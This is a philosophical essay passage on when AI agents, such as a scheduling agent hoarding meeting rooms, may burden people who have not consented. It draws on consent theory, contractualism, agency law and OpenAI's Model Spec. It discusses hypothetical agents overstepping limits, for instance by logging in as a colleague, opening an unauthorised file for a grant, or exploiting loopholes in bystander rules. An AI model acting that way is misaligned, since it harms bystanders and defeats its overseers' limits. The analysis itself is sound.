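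The argument does not apply to the manager's scheduling agent. Losing an hour a month is easy to understand, and the loss ends when the bookings stop. It ranks very low on Kim's scale of threats to autonomy, and one colleague's acceptance does not make anyone else easier to find. The argument would apply if the agent began reading staff emails to work out who could not afford to leave. As long as it only books rooms, the ten colleagues can consent to it.

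## What could justify affecting people who have not consented?

The ten colleagues could consent to the manager's scheduling agent, but nobody has asked them. Their lack of consent alone doesn't make the bookings wrong. People often affect one another without permission, and usually nobody thinks they should have asked for it.

### Why consent cannot always be necessary

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to harm someone before it violates that person's rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson explains why this is hard to answer. If the right not to be killed included a right not to have one's risk of death increased, every resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) calls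 this the problem of paralysis.

Sometimes it is impossible to respect every veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, imagines someone who would slightly endanger a pedestrian by going for a drive, but would slightly raise the chance of the floor collapsing onto the downstairs neighbour by staying at home. They have to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have a right to refuse.

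An obvious solution, ignoring risks below some threshold, is hard to justify. Nozick noticed that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, and if certain harms have no minimum size, it is odd to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can justify a threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to solve the problem by distinguishing two ways of thinking about risk instead of revising the idea of rights.

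Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations often override it. Hansson's account of when they do relies partly on reciprocity. One person may drive and endanger another if the other may do the same, as long as the whole arrangement is fair and benefits each person. The manager's agent fails this test because only the manager has one. Giving all ten colleagues agents would make the arrangement more equal, but everyone might end up worse off if eleven agents competed for the same rooms.

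At least five other answers are possible, and a second case helps to distinguish them. Suppose an agent rearranges the meetings of a team of thirteen. Twelve people save 1 hour a month each, and the thirteenth loses 10 because their meetings keep moving to awkward times. The team gains 2 hours overall. In the original case, the manager gains 5 hours and the ten colleagues lose 10 between them, so the office loses 5 overall.

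### Total benefit

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if no one is actually compensated. The team's agent passes this test, but the manager's agent fails because a gain of 5 hours cannot make up for a loss of 10.

The best argument for the test is that it lets a society make changes that help many people and hurt a few. If a town builds a road whenever the benefits exceed the harm, most residents will probably gain over the years, even though each road harms somebody.

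The answer can depend on the unit, however, and economists usually measure gains and losses in money. If the manager would pay $150 to save an hour and each colleague would pay $50, the manager's five hours are worth $750 and the colleagues' ten hours are worth $500. The manager's agent now passes the test, but only because the manager is richer or busier.

*Risk Ethics* raises the more basic objection that a large enough gain to others can justify any loss to one person. In Hansson's example, anyone who simply minimises expected deaths must prefer giving one person a 90 percent chance of being killed to giving each of a hundred people a 1 percent chance, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1. Many people would think that choice monstrous.

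Defenders can reply that people who lose from one decision will gain from later ones. This is reasonable for roads built in different parts of a town. It is less reasonable for an agent that has learned whose meetings are easiest to move, because it will probably move the same person's meetings every month.

### Paying instead of asking

A stricter approach requires the winners to pay. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without agreeing a price with the owner, whereas a liability rule lets someone take it without permission but makes them pay what a court or other outsider decides it is worth. Governments use a liability rule when they force owners to sell their land.

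A property rule can block changes that would benefit everyone. If a town needs a thousand small plots for a park, each owner has a reason to hold out for a higher price, and the park may never open. A liability rule lets the town take the plots without the owners' agreement but requires it to pay them. Endörfer similarly argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people would lose a great deal if useful but risky activities were banned, and that compensating victims is an important part of a compromise.

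The twelve team members could compensate their colleague by taking over 10 hours of her work, or 50 minutes each, and each would still be 10 minutes ahead. The manager would have to give up 10 hours to gain 5, so would do better to switch the agent off.

All this assumes that the colleagues who lost out were entitled to the rooms. If the manager was entitled to them, the colleagues would have to compensate the manager for stopping. Half an hour from each of them would cover the manager's 5 hours, and each would save an hour. The agent stops in both cases, but different people bear the loss. A compensation rule therefore has to start from a view of who is entitled to what.

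Another objection is that a rich company could treat compensation as a fee for doing whatever it likes. In Calabresi and Melamed's framework, the law can address this by keeping property rules for things that people especially want to control, such as their bodies and homes. Compensation is also impractical for the smallest harms, since a pedestrian who loses five seconds to a delivery robot would lose far more time filling in a claim.

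### Principles no one could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an action is permissible if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject, a view called contractualism. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) sets out three limits on the objections that count. An objection must be about how a principle affects a person, not about an impersonal value. It must concern a single individual, so people cannot add their objections together. And anybody in the same position must be able to make it.

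In the second case, the thirteenth team member would lose 10 hours if the agent ran, and each of the others would lose only 1 if it didn't. Her objection is the strongest, so she can reasonably reject the arrangement. She could still reject it if the agent saved an hour each for twelve hundred people instead of twelve people.

The result in the first case is more surprising. Forbidding the agent would deprive the manager of 5 hours, while allowing it would take only 1 hour from any one colleague. If only the size of each individual's loss matters, the manager has the strongest objection, so the agent may continue. This simple version of contractualism therefore reverses both verdicts based on total benefit.

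Scanlon has ways to avoid that result. The colleagues might object that it is unfair for one person to take over shared rooms, whatever the number of hours. They can also point out that they are judging a principle, which other managers could follow too. If six managers ran such agents, each colleague could lose 6 hours while each manager gained 5. Contractualists can add up losses that fall on the same person, so the colleagues would then have the strongest objection.

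Scanlon uses an example to argue against adding up losses across different people. A technician is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast, but leaving him there would mean an hour of severe pain. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would have a complaint nearly as serious as his.

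The number of people affected does seem to matter when the losses are closer in size. It would be strange to protect one person from losing 5 hours by making a thousand people lose 4 each. Some philosophers argue that numbers should count only when individual losses are similar, but they then have to say how similar. For example, it is unclear whether a 1-hour loss is close enough to a 5-hour loss for ten people's 1-hour losses to outweigh one person's 5-hour loss.

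Contractualists also disagree about when to judge a risk. Suppose the team's agent draws lots each month to decide who loses the 10 hours. Before the draw, everyone has a 12 in 13 chance of gaining 1 hour and a 1 in 13 chance of losing 10, for an average gain of about 9 minutes. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by these prospects. This view is called ex ante contractualism, and it implies that nobody has a complaint. An ex post contractualist looks at the outcome, in which somebody loses 10 hours so that others can each gain 1.

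Both the ex post and ex ante views face problems. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view but accepts that it seems to prohibit some valuable activities, presumably including driving, which will certainly kill some people. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If good prospects were enough to justify the risk, it is unclear what complaint the victims could still have. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* also rejects the ex ante view, because its wider implications would be very hard for contractualists to accept.

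*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective chance of harm, not by people's uncertainty about it. This could matter for an agent that always moves the meetings of whoever has the fewest other commitments. That person is bound to lose from the start, even if nobody has worked out who it is. A real lottery would give them a chance of keeping their meeting times.

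### Consent that people ought to give

The philosopher David Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger says he won't take orders from her. Estlund argues that because it is wrong of him to refuse, his refusal has no effect, and she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. Unlike ordinary hypothetical consent, it does not depend on what the passenger would have said.

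The obvious worry is that imaginary agreement adds nothing to the justification. The passenger should help because people are hurt, and that reason seems sufficient on its own. Simmons has the same complaint about appeals to what rational people would accept. A person's duty to help also doesn't always permit others to take that help without consent. A rich man may have a duty to give to charity, but the charity still can't take the money from his bank account.

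Estlund can answer that his argument is about who may give orders, not who may take property. This reply defends his theory but makes it less useful here, since agents mostly affect bystanders by taking rooms, time and data.

Even if the idea did extend to rooms, it would be hard to show that the colleagues have a duty to agree. Giving up an hour a month to save the manager five would be kind, and so would giving up ten hours to help twelve teammates, but refusing would not be wrong in either case. Nobody could decently refuse, however, if the agent cleared a room because someone had collapsed and a doctor needed the space.

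### A say for everyone affected

The philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on who has control. A slave with a kind master may suffer no interference, but is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. By this standard, the ten colleagues have a complaint even in a month when the agent takes no rooms, if the manager's goodwill is all that prevents it from taking them. The remedy is to give the colleagues enough control over the agent that the manager cannot ignore their interests.

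The political theorist Robert Goodin examined a related principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He concluded that, taken strictly, the principle would give almost everybody a say, because who is affected depends on what people decide, and they could decide almost anything.

Steel runs into the same difficulty with a French trial of an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The results could affect gay men who did not enrol, so perhaps they should have a say. But if the drug made bacteria more resistant, other sexually active people and many others throughout the health system could suffer too, so there is no natural limit to who should have a say. Steel's solution is to rely on democratic government, which already includes a very wide group. On this view, researchers who follow the laws of a legitimate democracy have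 the community's permission.

Voting does not protect everyone. If the thirteen team members voted only on how their own hours would change, twelve would side with the agent and one against, even if that one had to give up 100 hours. Pettit therefore also wants people to be able to contest decisions, preferably in a process where the challenge is heard by someone who does not benefit from them.

With everyone's hours counting equally, the five answers compare as follows.

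| Justification | Manager gains 5 hours, ten colleagues lose 1 each | Twelve people gain 1 hour each, one loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Compensation | Allows it only if the manager repays 10 hours | Allows it if the twelve repay 10 hours |
| Comparing individual losses | Allows it on size alone | Forbids it |
| Normative consent | Gives no support | Gives no support |
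| A say for everyone affected | Depends on whether the colleagues can challenge it | Depends on whether the loser can challenge it |

The second case is easier to fix. If the loss rotated through the team, each person would gain 12 hours and lose 10 over thirteen months, finishing 2 hours ahead. The thirteenth member would then have little reason to object. Rotation cannot fix the first case, because the agent in that case wastes more time than it saves.

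### How medical research protects bystanders

Medical researchers have dealt with a more dangerous version of this problem in human challenge trials, where they deliberately infect volunteers who have signed consent forms to study a disease or test a vaccine. Those volunteers might infect other people who never agreed to the risk.

In 2016 scientists proposed a challenge trial for Zika, a virus that can cause serious brain damage in fetuses. A panel of outside experts assessed the idea, and NIAID, the US government's institute for infectious diseases, published the panel's report. The panel thought bystanders needed especially strong protection because most have not consented and may not know they are at risk, and some, such as children, cannot protect their own interests. It concluded that risks to bystanders would be reasonable only if researchers could reduce those risks "to near-zero".

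Nobody could promise that at the time, because studies had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, but most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than 10 days. The panel members also doubted that the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risks, as some of them explained for The Hastings Center.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues then argued in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that the problem went well beyond Zika, and that existing regulation and ethics oversight dealt poorly with risks to bystanders. The boards that approve trials are responsible for protecting participants, so "no one is on the hook" for anyone else, as Shah put it in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. The paper proposed that funding agencies look out for trials that have both a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves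 and a contentious risk whose benefit to society is very uncertain. A small group of outside reviewers would assess these trials and publish its opinion.

In 2026 Steel reported that US rules still set no specific limit on the risks to nonparticipants and did not require their consent. This weakens Steel's claim that following the law is enough, because if legislators never considered nonparticipants, it isn't clear that they decided to let researchers endanger them. Steel could answer that citizens are free to campaign for a new law, but they would first have to know about the risk.

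A Zika trial eventually went ahead with 20 women. According to Health Business, they stayed in a research unit until they were free of the virus and agreed to use highly effective contraception for two months. The panel had suggested enrolling only women, even though the greatest danger is to a fetus. A male volunteer could infect a partner who knew nothing about the trial, whereas a female volunteer can learn about the danger and agree to avoid pregnancy. Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) reported that the researchers had started a similar study in men, who were to stay as inpatients until they cleared the virus.

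These safeguards put the burden on people who have agreed to it. Asking bystanders for consent instead can do more harm. In some HIV trials, participants stop their medication and may then be able to infect their partners. *Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* warns that contacting partners for consent could cause conflict, reveal secret relationships and deter people from taking part. It suggests that researchers at least talk to participants about the risk to their partners.

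A near-zero limit makes sense for an infection that can disable a child, but it would be far too strict for booking meeting rooms, as it would be for driving. AI companies could still copy the idea of making volunteers bear the burden. A delivery robot could wait for pedestrians to pass, and the manager's agent could book less popular times, so that the inconvenience falls on the people who chose to use an agent.

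### Asking a model what people would agree to

An agent often has to act before anyone can hold a vote or convene a panel. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should approximate the agreement the affected people would reach if they could bargain. "Resource rational" means that the agent should use only as much time and computing power as the decision warrants.

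Their contractualism differs from Scanlon's. They treat a contract as an arrangement that makes everyone better off, and suggest measuring how good it is by multiplying the gains of all N people together:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Each Δu is what one person gains compared with not cooperating. Multiplying these gains favours balanced deals. If two people share 2 hours equally, the product is 1 × 1 = 1, but if one gets 1.9 hours and the other 0.1, it is 0.19.

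Finding the best arrangement may take too long, so the agent chooses a method of reasoning. It can apply an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, simulate a negotiation, or bring in the actual people. It should pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the effort the method takes. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile when the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the extra effort.

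In the calendar cases, the formula works only if the agent first rules out arrangements that leave someone worse off. Otherwise the ten colleagues' losses of 1 would multiply to +1, because an even number of minus signs cancel out, and the manager's agent would score 5. No deal can allow the manager's agent to continue, because there is no overall gain to share. The team's agent can continue if each of the twelve gives the thirteenth about 51 minutes of help, which leaves all thirteen about 9 minutes ahead.

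Levine and colleagues tested four models on stories in which breaking a rule might benefit everyone. In one, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In another, an AI research assistant can win a $1 million grant by opening a file it has no permission to read, and it cannot reach the file's owner. In the easy cases, the harm was large and the benefit small, so following the rule was right.

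Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods had results in between, with high accuracy on easy cases for less computation.

But the researchers set the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and told the bargaining models to look for mutual benefit. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can apply this method, but not that the people in the stories would accept the results.

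### What a simulated agreement leaves out

Hank's neighbour would probably give up a flower for a share of $1 million, but in the story Hank may spend the money however he likes. If he keeps it all, the neighbour loses a flower and gains nothing. The imagined deal then meets only Kaldor and Hicks's test, in which the winner could compensate the loser but doesn't have to. An agent that relies on a simulated bargain should also have to carry out the terms of that bargain.

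The result also depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Levine et al. say that a contract should leave each person better off than their best outside option. If a colleague's outside option is an office without the agent, losing an hour makes her worse off. If it is changing teams, and that would be as bad for her as losing 4 hours, then staying and losing 1 hour counts as a gain of 3. A simulation with that starting point could approve taking almost 4 hours from her, and would again treat her ability to leave as consent.

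The instructions for simulated bargaining also told the models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. That assumption may be harmless for Hank, who will probably never meet the stranger again. It is risky for software, because thousands of copies of an assistant could each decide that their own grant application justified opening a private file. Another method Levine and colleagues recommend, asking what would happen if every copy did the same, would help catch this.

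Evidence is mixed on whether models can predict what a particular person would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as specific people would. In many cases their answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's own expectations, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) found that models given a person's background and earlier ratings were better than the other methods tested at predicting how effective that person would find new messages.

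Consent is supposed to protect the unusual colleague as well as the average one. The average colleague might not mind losing an hour, but one who has to leave at four to look after a parent might. A model might be able to predict her answer, but it would have to collect personal information about her to avoid asking her a question. It would also be working for the manager, who benefits if it predicts that she would agree.

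Even a perfect prediction of her answer would not be the same as her agreement, and unlike an unconscious patient, she can answer. Levine and colleagues treat negotiation between the actual people as the closest thing to their ideal, and simulation as a substitute that takes fewer resources. For ten people in the same office, negotiating takes one email. The agent could still use a simulation to draft that email, by working out which bookings are likely to cause trouble and what the manager might offer in return.

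## Should an agent put its user first?

If an agent looks for the deal everyone would accept, as Levine and colleagues propose, it no longer works only for the manager. The manager could reasonably object, because people hire lawyers, estate agents and assistants to take their side. An assistant who keeps giving the boss's meeting room to someone who seems to need it more may be fired.

### The case for loyalty

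Much of the recent writing in favour of loyal agents is about protecting users from the companies that build those agents. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar (2025) call for user-controlled "agent advocates" instead of "platform agents" controlled by large internet companies. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for people to switch services.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, calls for legislation that gives developers and deployers a duty of loyalty to users, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that might influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use the data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and the user's approval before certain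 high-stakes actions. An AI travel agent would breach this duty if it booked an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

An agent can follow all of this without harming bystanders. A travel agent can ignore the hotel chain's commission and still refuse to cancel another guest's reservation. But the brief does little to protect bystanders. The duty is owed only to the user, so if a meeting host lets the notetaker's company train models on the recording, the other participants may have no say.

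One argument for putting the user ahead of bystanders is that users cannot rely on an agent that might side with someone else. If a manager asks for a room at two o'clock and the agent silently decides that a colleague's interview matters more, the manager won't find out until two. After that, the manager will check every booking by hand and lose the time the agent had saved.

The agent may also be wrong about the colleague. It can see a calendar entry called "interview", but perhaps not the text message in which the candidate cancelled. And once people learn that the agent gives way to need, they have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their meetings are. OpenAI tells its models not to fall for a similar trick, in which a message claims that thousands of people will die unless the model ignores its instructions.

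Deciding whose needs come first is arguably not the agent's job, since offices have people who allocate rooms, and countries have legislatures and courts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not train models to obey only the instructions the company considers good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". One company's idea of fairness would apply in a great many offices at once.

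These are good arguments against an agent that weighs everyone's interests afresh each time, but they are much weaker against a fixed limit. A rule such as "Never hold more than one room per meeting" is as predictable as pure loyalty and requires no guesses about who needs what. The office can also write the rule, so the agent doesn't have to invent it.

### What pure loyalty leaves out

An agent that gives bystanders no weight would take the same rooms to save the manager five minutes, even though the colleagues would lose ten hours. A human assistant might do this too, but would have to keep working with the people who lost their rooms.

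Law is often slow, which is a problem for defenders of loyalty who would leave it to set the limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues give two examples. Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. Early smartphones left their owners' data largely open to app developers, and Apple and Google tightened the rules only after several years, a series of scandals and intervention by the Federal Trade Commission. People affected by someone else's agent in a meeting may not even be customers of the company that makes it, as the smartphone owners were, and legislatures are unlikely to regulate meeting rooms.

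Small harms also add up when everybody has a loyal agent. Suppose the manager and the ten colleagues each run one, and each agent saves its user 5 hours a month but takes 1 hour from each of the other ten people. Everyone gains 5 hours from their own agent and loses 10 to the others, so all eleven are 5 hours a month worse off than if nobody had an agent. Nobody can fix this alone, because a colleague who switches off her agent gives up the 5 hours it saves her and still loses 10 to the others.

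Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Eleven perfectly loyal agents have made all their users worse off. A limit on every agent could help every user, so even someone who cares only about users has a reason to want one.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which is whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups, including the externalities it imposes on other people. The problem here is that the eleven agents have direct alignment but lack social alignment.

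The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent books the wrong room, better engineering can help, because its user and its developer both want it to work properly. But if it books the right room and ten other people suffer as a result, the conflict is between people, and a more capable agent may make it worse. Korinek and Balwit therefore think social alignment requires governments and other institutions to enforce existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI, and to create new norms for the systems themselves.

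Competition between AI companies probably won't produce those norms. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This competition gives users some protection, but it works against bystanders. For example, a manager choosing between two scheduling agents has good reason to pick the pushier one.

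### What agency law adds

Human agents face the same conflict between loyalty to the principal and fairness to everyone else. Agency law handles it by requiring loyalty and also giving outsiders claims of their own, a combination that Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected. In American law, as the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets it out, outsiders have three main protections:

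- **The principal's liability.** A principal has to honour contracts that the agent had authority to make. This includes contracts the agent only appeared to have authority to make, if the principal created that appearance. Employers must also pay for wrongful harm that employees cause in the course of their work.
- **The warranty of authority.** Someone who makes a contract on another person's behalf implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If an assistant orders lunch for forty without permission and the company refuses to pay, the caterer can claim from the assistant, unless the caterer knew.
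- **The agent's own duties.** An assistant who defrauds a supplier is personally liable, even if the boss ordered the fraud and kept the money.

These rules give principals a reason to supervise their agents, and give agents a reason to refuse some orders.

Only the principal's liability carries over easily to software. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, and that a program's warranty would be worthless because it has no assets to pay damages. They therefore treat agency law as a template for new duties on companies, and do not expect courts to apply it to AI agents automatically.

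They also propose that agents carry verifiable credentials, which could serve part of the warranty's purpose. These would show who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. At present, an agent uses the login details its user has shared, so a bank can't tell it apart from the user and can't refuse requests that go beyond what the user authorised.

All of this helps counterparties more than bystanders. The caterer can sue over a broken promise, and a cyclist hit by an employee's van can sue over an injury, but a colleague who can't find a meeting room has neither a broken promise nor an injury to sue over.

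The American Bar Association's model rules go a little further and forbid lawyers to use methods that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. A similar rule would stop the scheduling agent from booking rooms just to keep another team out. It would still allow any booking that saved the manager time, however many people it inconvenienced.

### Agents that follow the law

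In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should be designed to be loyal to their principals only within the law, and to refuse to act illegally even if the principal insists. They think this matters most in high-stakes settings such as government. An official who orders something illegal today needs staff to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, but an official with thousands of obedient agents could have the order carried out without those staff.

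O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents. Earlier writers had imagined translating a few specific laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues consider this unnecessary because language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject imposing duties on agents because nobody could enforce a duty against software. The two ideas could be combined. A duty on the agent could define what it must refuse to do, and the company could be liable for building an agent that did not refuse.

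A law-following agent would protect some bystanders well. In California, a notetaker of this kind would not secretly record confidential meetings, even if the host told it to. Where only federal law applied, it could usually record them secretly, so it would first need to work out where the participants were.

But a lot of harm is lawful. The ten colleagues have no legal right to the rooms, so an agent could keep taking them without breaking the law. Extending the law to cover this would be a bad idea, because people don't want judges to decide who gets which room. Limits on small lawful harms have to come from other sources, such as an office policy or the way the company designs the agent to behave.

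### OpenAI's rules on side effects

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, the company added two sections about agents to its Model Spec. One covers the scope of an agent's autonomy, and the other covers side effects, meaning changes an agent causes that are not part of its task.

In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI requires the agent and user to share a clear understanding of the agent's scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent may not exceed this scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields such as permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. The form has no field for burdens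 on other people, though the manager could describe them in the space for additional details.

Within its scope, the agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and keep its actions in proportion to the task. It should favour approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users". The mention of non-users is the colleagues' best protection in the section, which is otherwise mostly about the user. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files on the user's computer. The "bad surprises" the agent should avoid are outcomes the *user* might not have intended.

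The clause gives non-users some consideration but no veto. OpenAI's 2026 explanation describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against others, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. If two rooms would suit the manager equally well, the agent should clearly take the one that fewer people want. The clause helps much less when the agent must decide how many minutes the manager should lose to save a colleague an hour.

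The same edition forbids models from pursuing their own goals, including acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". An agent that finds false expense claims in the manager's email should not report them to the finance department. It should still refuse to forge a receipt, because declining to break the law is different from policing someone else. OpenAI itself monitors its services for misuse and, after human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

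The ban on enforcing morality is also compatible with concern for non-users. The agent can choose a less popular room and still be doing the manager's task, but cancelling the manager's meeting because the bookings are unfair would replace that task with another. The model may help a user think through a difficulty with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own, even with friendly intentions. So the scheduling agent could not write to the ten colleagues to negotiate unless the manager asked it to.

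OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition groups its guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This could help the colleagues, because people in many offices release rooms they no longer need, and an agent that follows local norms should do the same.

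Another change goes the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had moved the section on side effects from "root" level, which users cannot override, to "user" level, which they can override explicitly. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but reported that the AI model Claude Opus thought it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, since the manager could already list inconvenience to colleagues as an acceptable side effect. But the change makes clear that the manager can remove the colleagues' protection and benefits from doing so.

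A default that users can override is still useful. Many people leave defaults alone, and a manager who wants to remove this one has to tell the agent explicitly, which makes it harder to blame the software later. The developer's instructions also outrank the user's. If the employer sets up the agent and its instructions rank as the developer's, it can cap the number of rooms, and the manager cannot lift the cap. The colleagues would probably do better to lobby the IT department than to argue with the agent. Such rules are not guarantees, however. When OpenAI tested later GPT-5 models against the Spec, they scored only in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

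### Four requests from the manager

The positions differ less than the debate suggests, and they differ mainly over lawful harms. The table shows what the scheduling agent would probably do under each position. Giving everyone equal weight is the opposite extreme from pure loyalty to the user.

| The manager's request | Pure loyalty | Law-following | OpenAI's rules | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
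| Book a free room for a meeting | Book it | Book it | Book it | Book it unless someone needs it more |
| Hold three rooms until the manager picks one | Hold all three | Hold all three | Hold one, or ask | Hold one |
| Log in as a colleague and cancel her booking | Do it if it helps the manager | Refuse | Refuse | Usually refuse |
| Keep taking scarce rooms, saving 5 hours and costing others 10 | Continue | Continue | Look for less disruptive options, and continue if the manager insists | Stop |

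Firm rules are safer than pure loyalty or equal weight for everyone, because either could lead an agent to log in as a colleague. A purely loyal agent might do it for the manager, and an agent that gives everyone equal weight might do it for the greater good if it became convinced that the colleague's meeting was pointless.

Loyalty to the user and concern for bystanders often lead to the same action. Human agents have a duty to tell their principals relevant facts, and the manager may not know that the bookings take ten hours a month from the team. A manager who knew might want fewer bookings, out of kindness or because people get less done without a room to meet in. Under OpenAI's October 2025 edition, models should assume that users have a weak preference for kindness unless there is evidence otherwise, so a request for a good room should not be read as permission to ignore the effect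 on everyone else.

The agent can also help the colleagues without making the manager worse off. Suppose 6 of the colleagues' 10 lost hours come from bookings where another room or time would have suited the manager just as well. A completely loyal agent could move those meetings. The colleagues would then lose 4 hours in total while the manager still gained 5, so even an agent that gave everyone equal weight could let the remaining bookings stand.

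If the manager needs every one of those rooms, the two sides disagree again. Their employer is a better judge than the agent, which knows too little about the colleagues' work, or the manager, who benefits from the bookings. The employer pays for everyone's time and is losing 10 hours of work to gain 5. It could limit the bookings and still let the agent put the manager first within that limit. A pedestrian and a delivery company don't share an employer, so a body like the city council would have to set the limit for pavement robots.

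## How could a rule about bystanders be written precisely?

An employer that decides to limit the manager's agent still has to specify the limit. OpenAI's request that agents be minimally disruptive to non-users contains no number, so two careful engineers could follow it and still build very different agents. A more precise rule could put a weight on other people's losses, cap what any one person loses, ban certain acts, or require the agent to ask, notify or stop.

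### Four rules for the scheduling agent

A weighted sum compares the user's gain, G, with the bystanders' total loss, L. The agent acts only if

G > λL

where λ (lambda) is the weight on an hour of a bystander's time. The manager gains 5 hours and the colleagues lose 10, so the agent may continue only if λ is below 0.5. An agent with λ = 0 is purely loyal to its user, and one with λ = 1 counts everyone equally. An office that sets λ at 0.6 has decided that an hour of a colleague's time is worth 36 minutes of the manager's.

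With λ at 0.6, the manager needs a gain of more than 6 hours and could falsely claim to save 7. The manager could also bundle the bookings with a task that harms nobody. If the agent saves another 3 hours by writing up meeting minutes, the whole package gains 8 hours and passes. The office can prevent this by testing the bookings separately. Rounding is another loophole, since an agent that ignores losses under five minutes could take an hour from each colleague in twenty steps of three minutes.

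A cap of 30 minutes a month on any one person's loss would also stop the agent, and nobody would have to estimate the manager's gain. But the agent could comply by spreading the same 10 hours over twenty people, and the cap doesn't limit the total loss if enough people share it. Three managers' agents could each take 25 minutes from the same colleague, who would lose an hour and a quarter. The cap therefore has to cover all the agents together, so they need a shared record of each person's losses.

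Bans are the easiest rules to check. If an agent may never cancel someone else's booking or hold two rooms for one meeting, a reviewer can check its log for violations. But a manager who wants three rooms can evade the second ban by inventing two extra meetings. More importantly, bans don't prevent most of the harm in the example, which comes from ordinary bookings that nobody would forbid individually.

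A duty to ask, notify or stop leaves the judgement to the people who know what they are losing. The manager's agent could undermine it by sending a notice late on Friday with a deadline of 8 a.m. on Monday. A colleague who wants a room for herself can also abuse it by objecting to every booking. Reading the notices takes time too. If the agent makes 40 bookings a month and ten colleagues each spend a minute reading about each one, they lose 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than the manager gains. In ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, the software executive Maurice Sikkink similarly says that showing users a consent pop-up at every step "would make agents almost pointless". He would rather keep the agent inside a clearly defined boundary.

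An agent may find these loopholes without anyone intending it to, because it searches for bookings that satisfy the rule and still save the manager time. Combining the rules helps, because invented meetings get past the ban but the losses they cause still count toward the cap. Spreading the loss over twenty people gets past the cap, but the weighted sum still includes 10 hours.

### Should captive people count for more?

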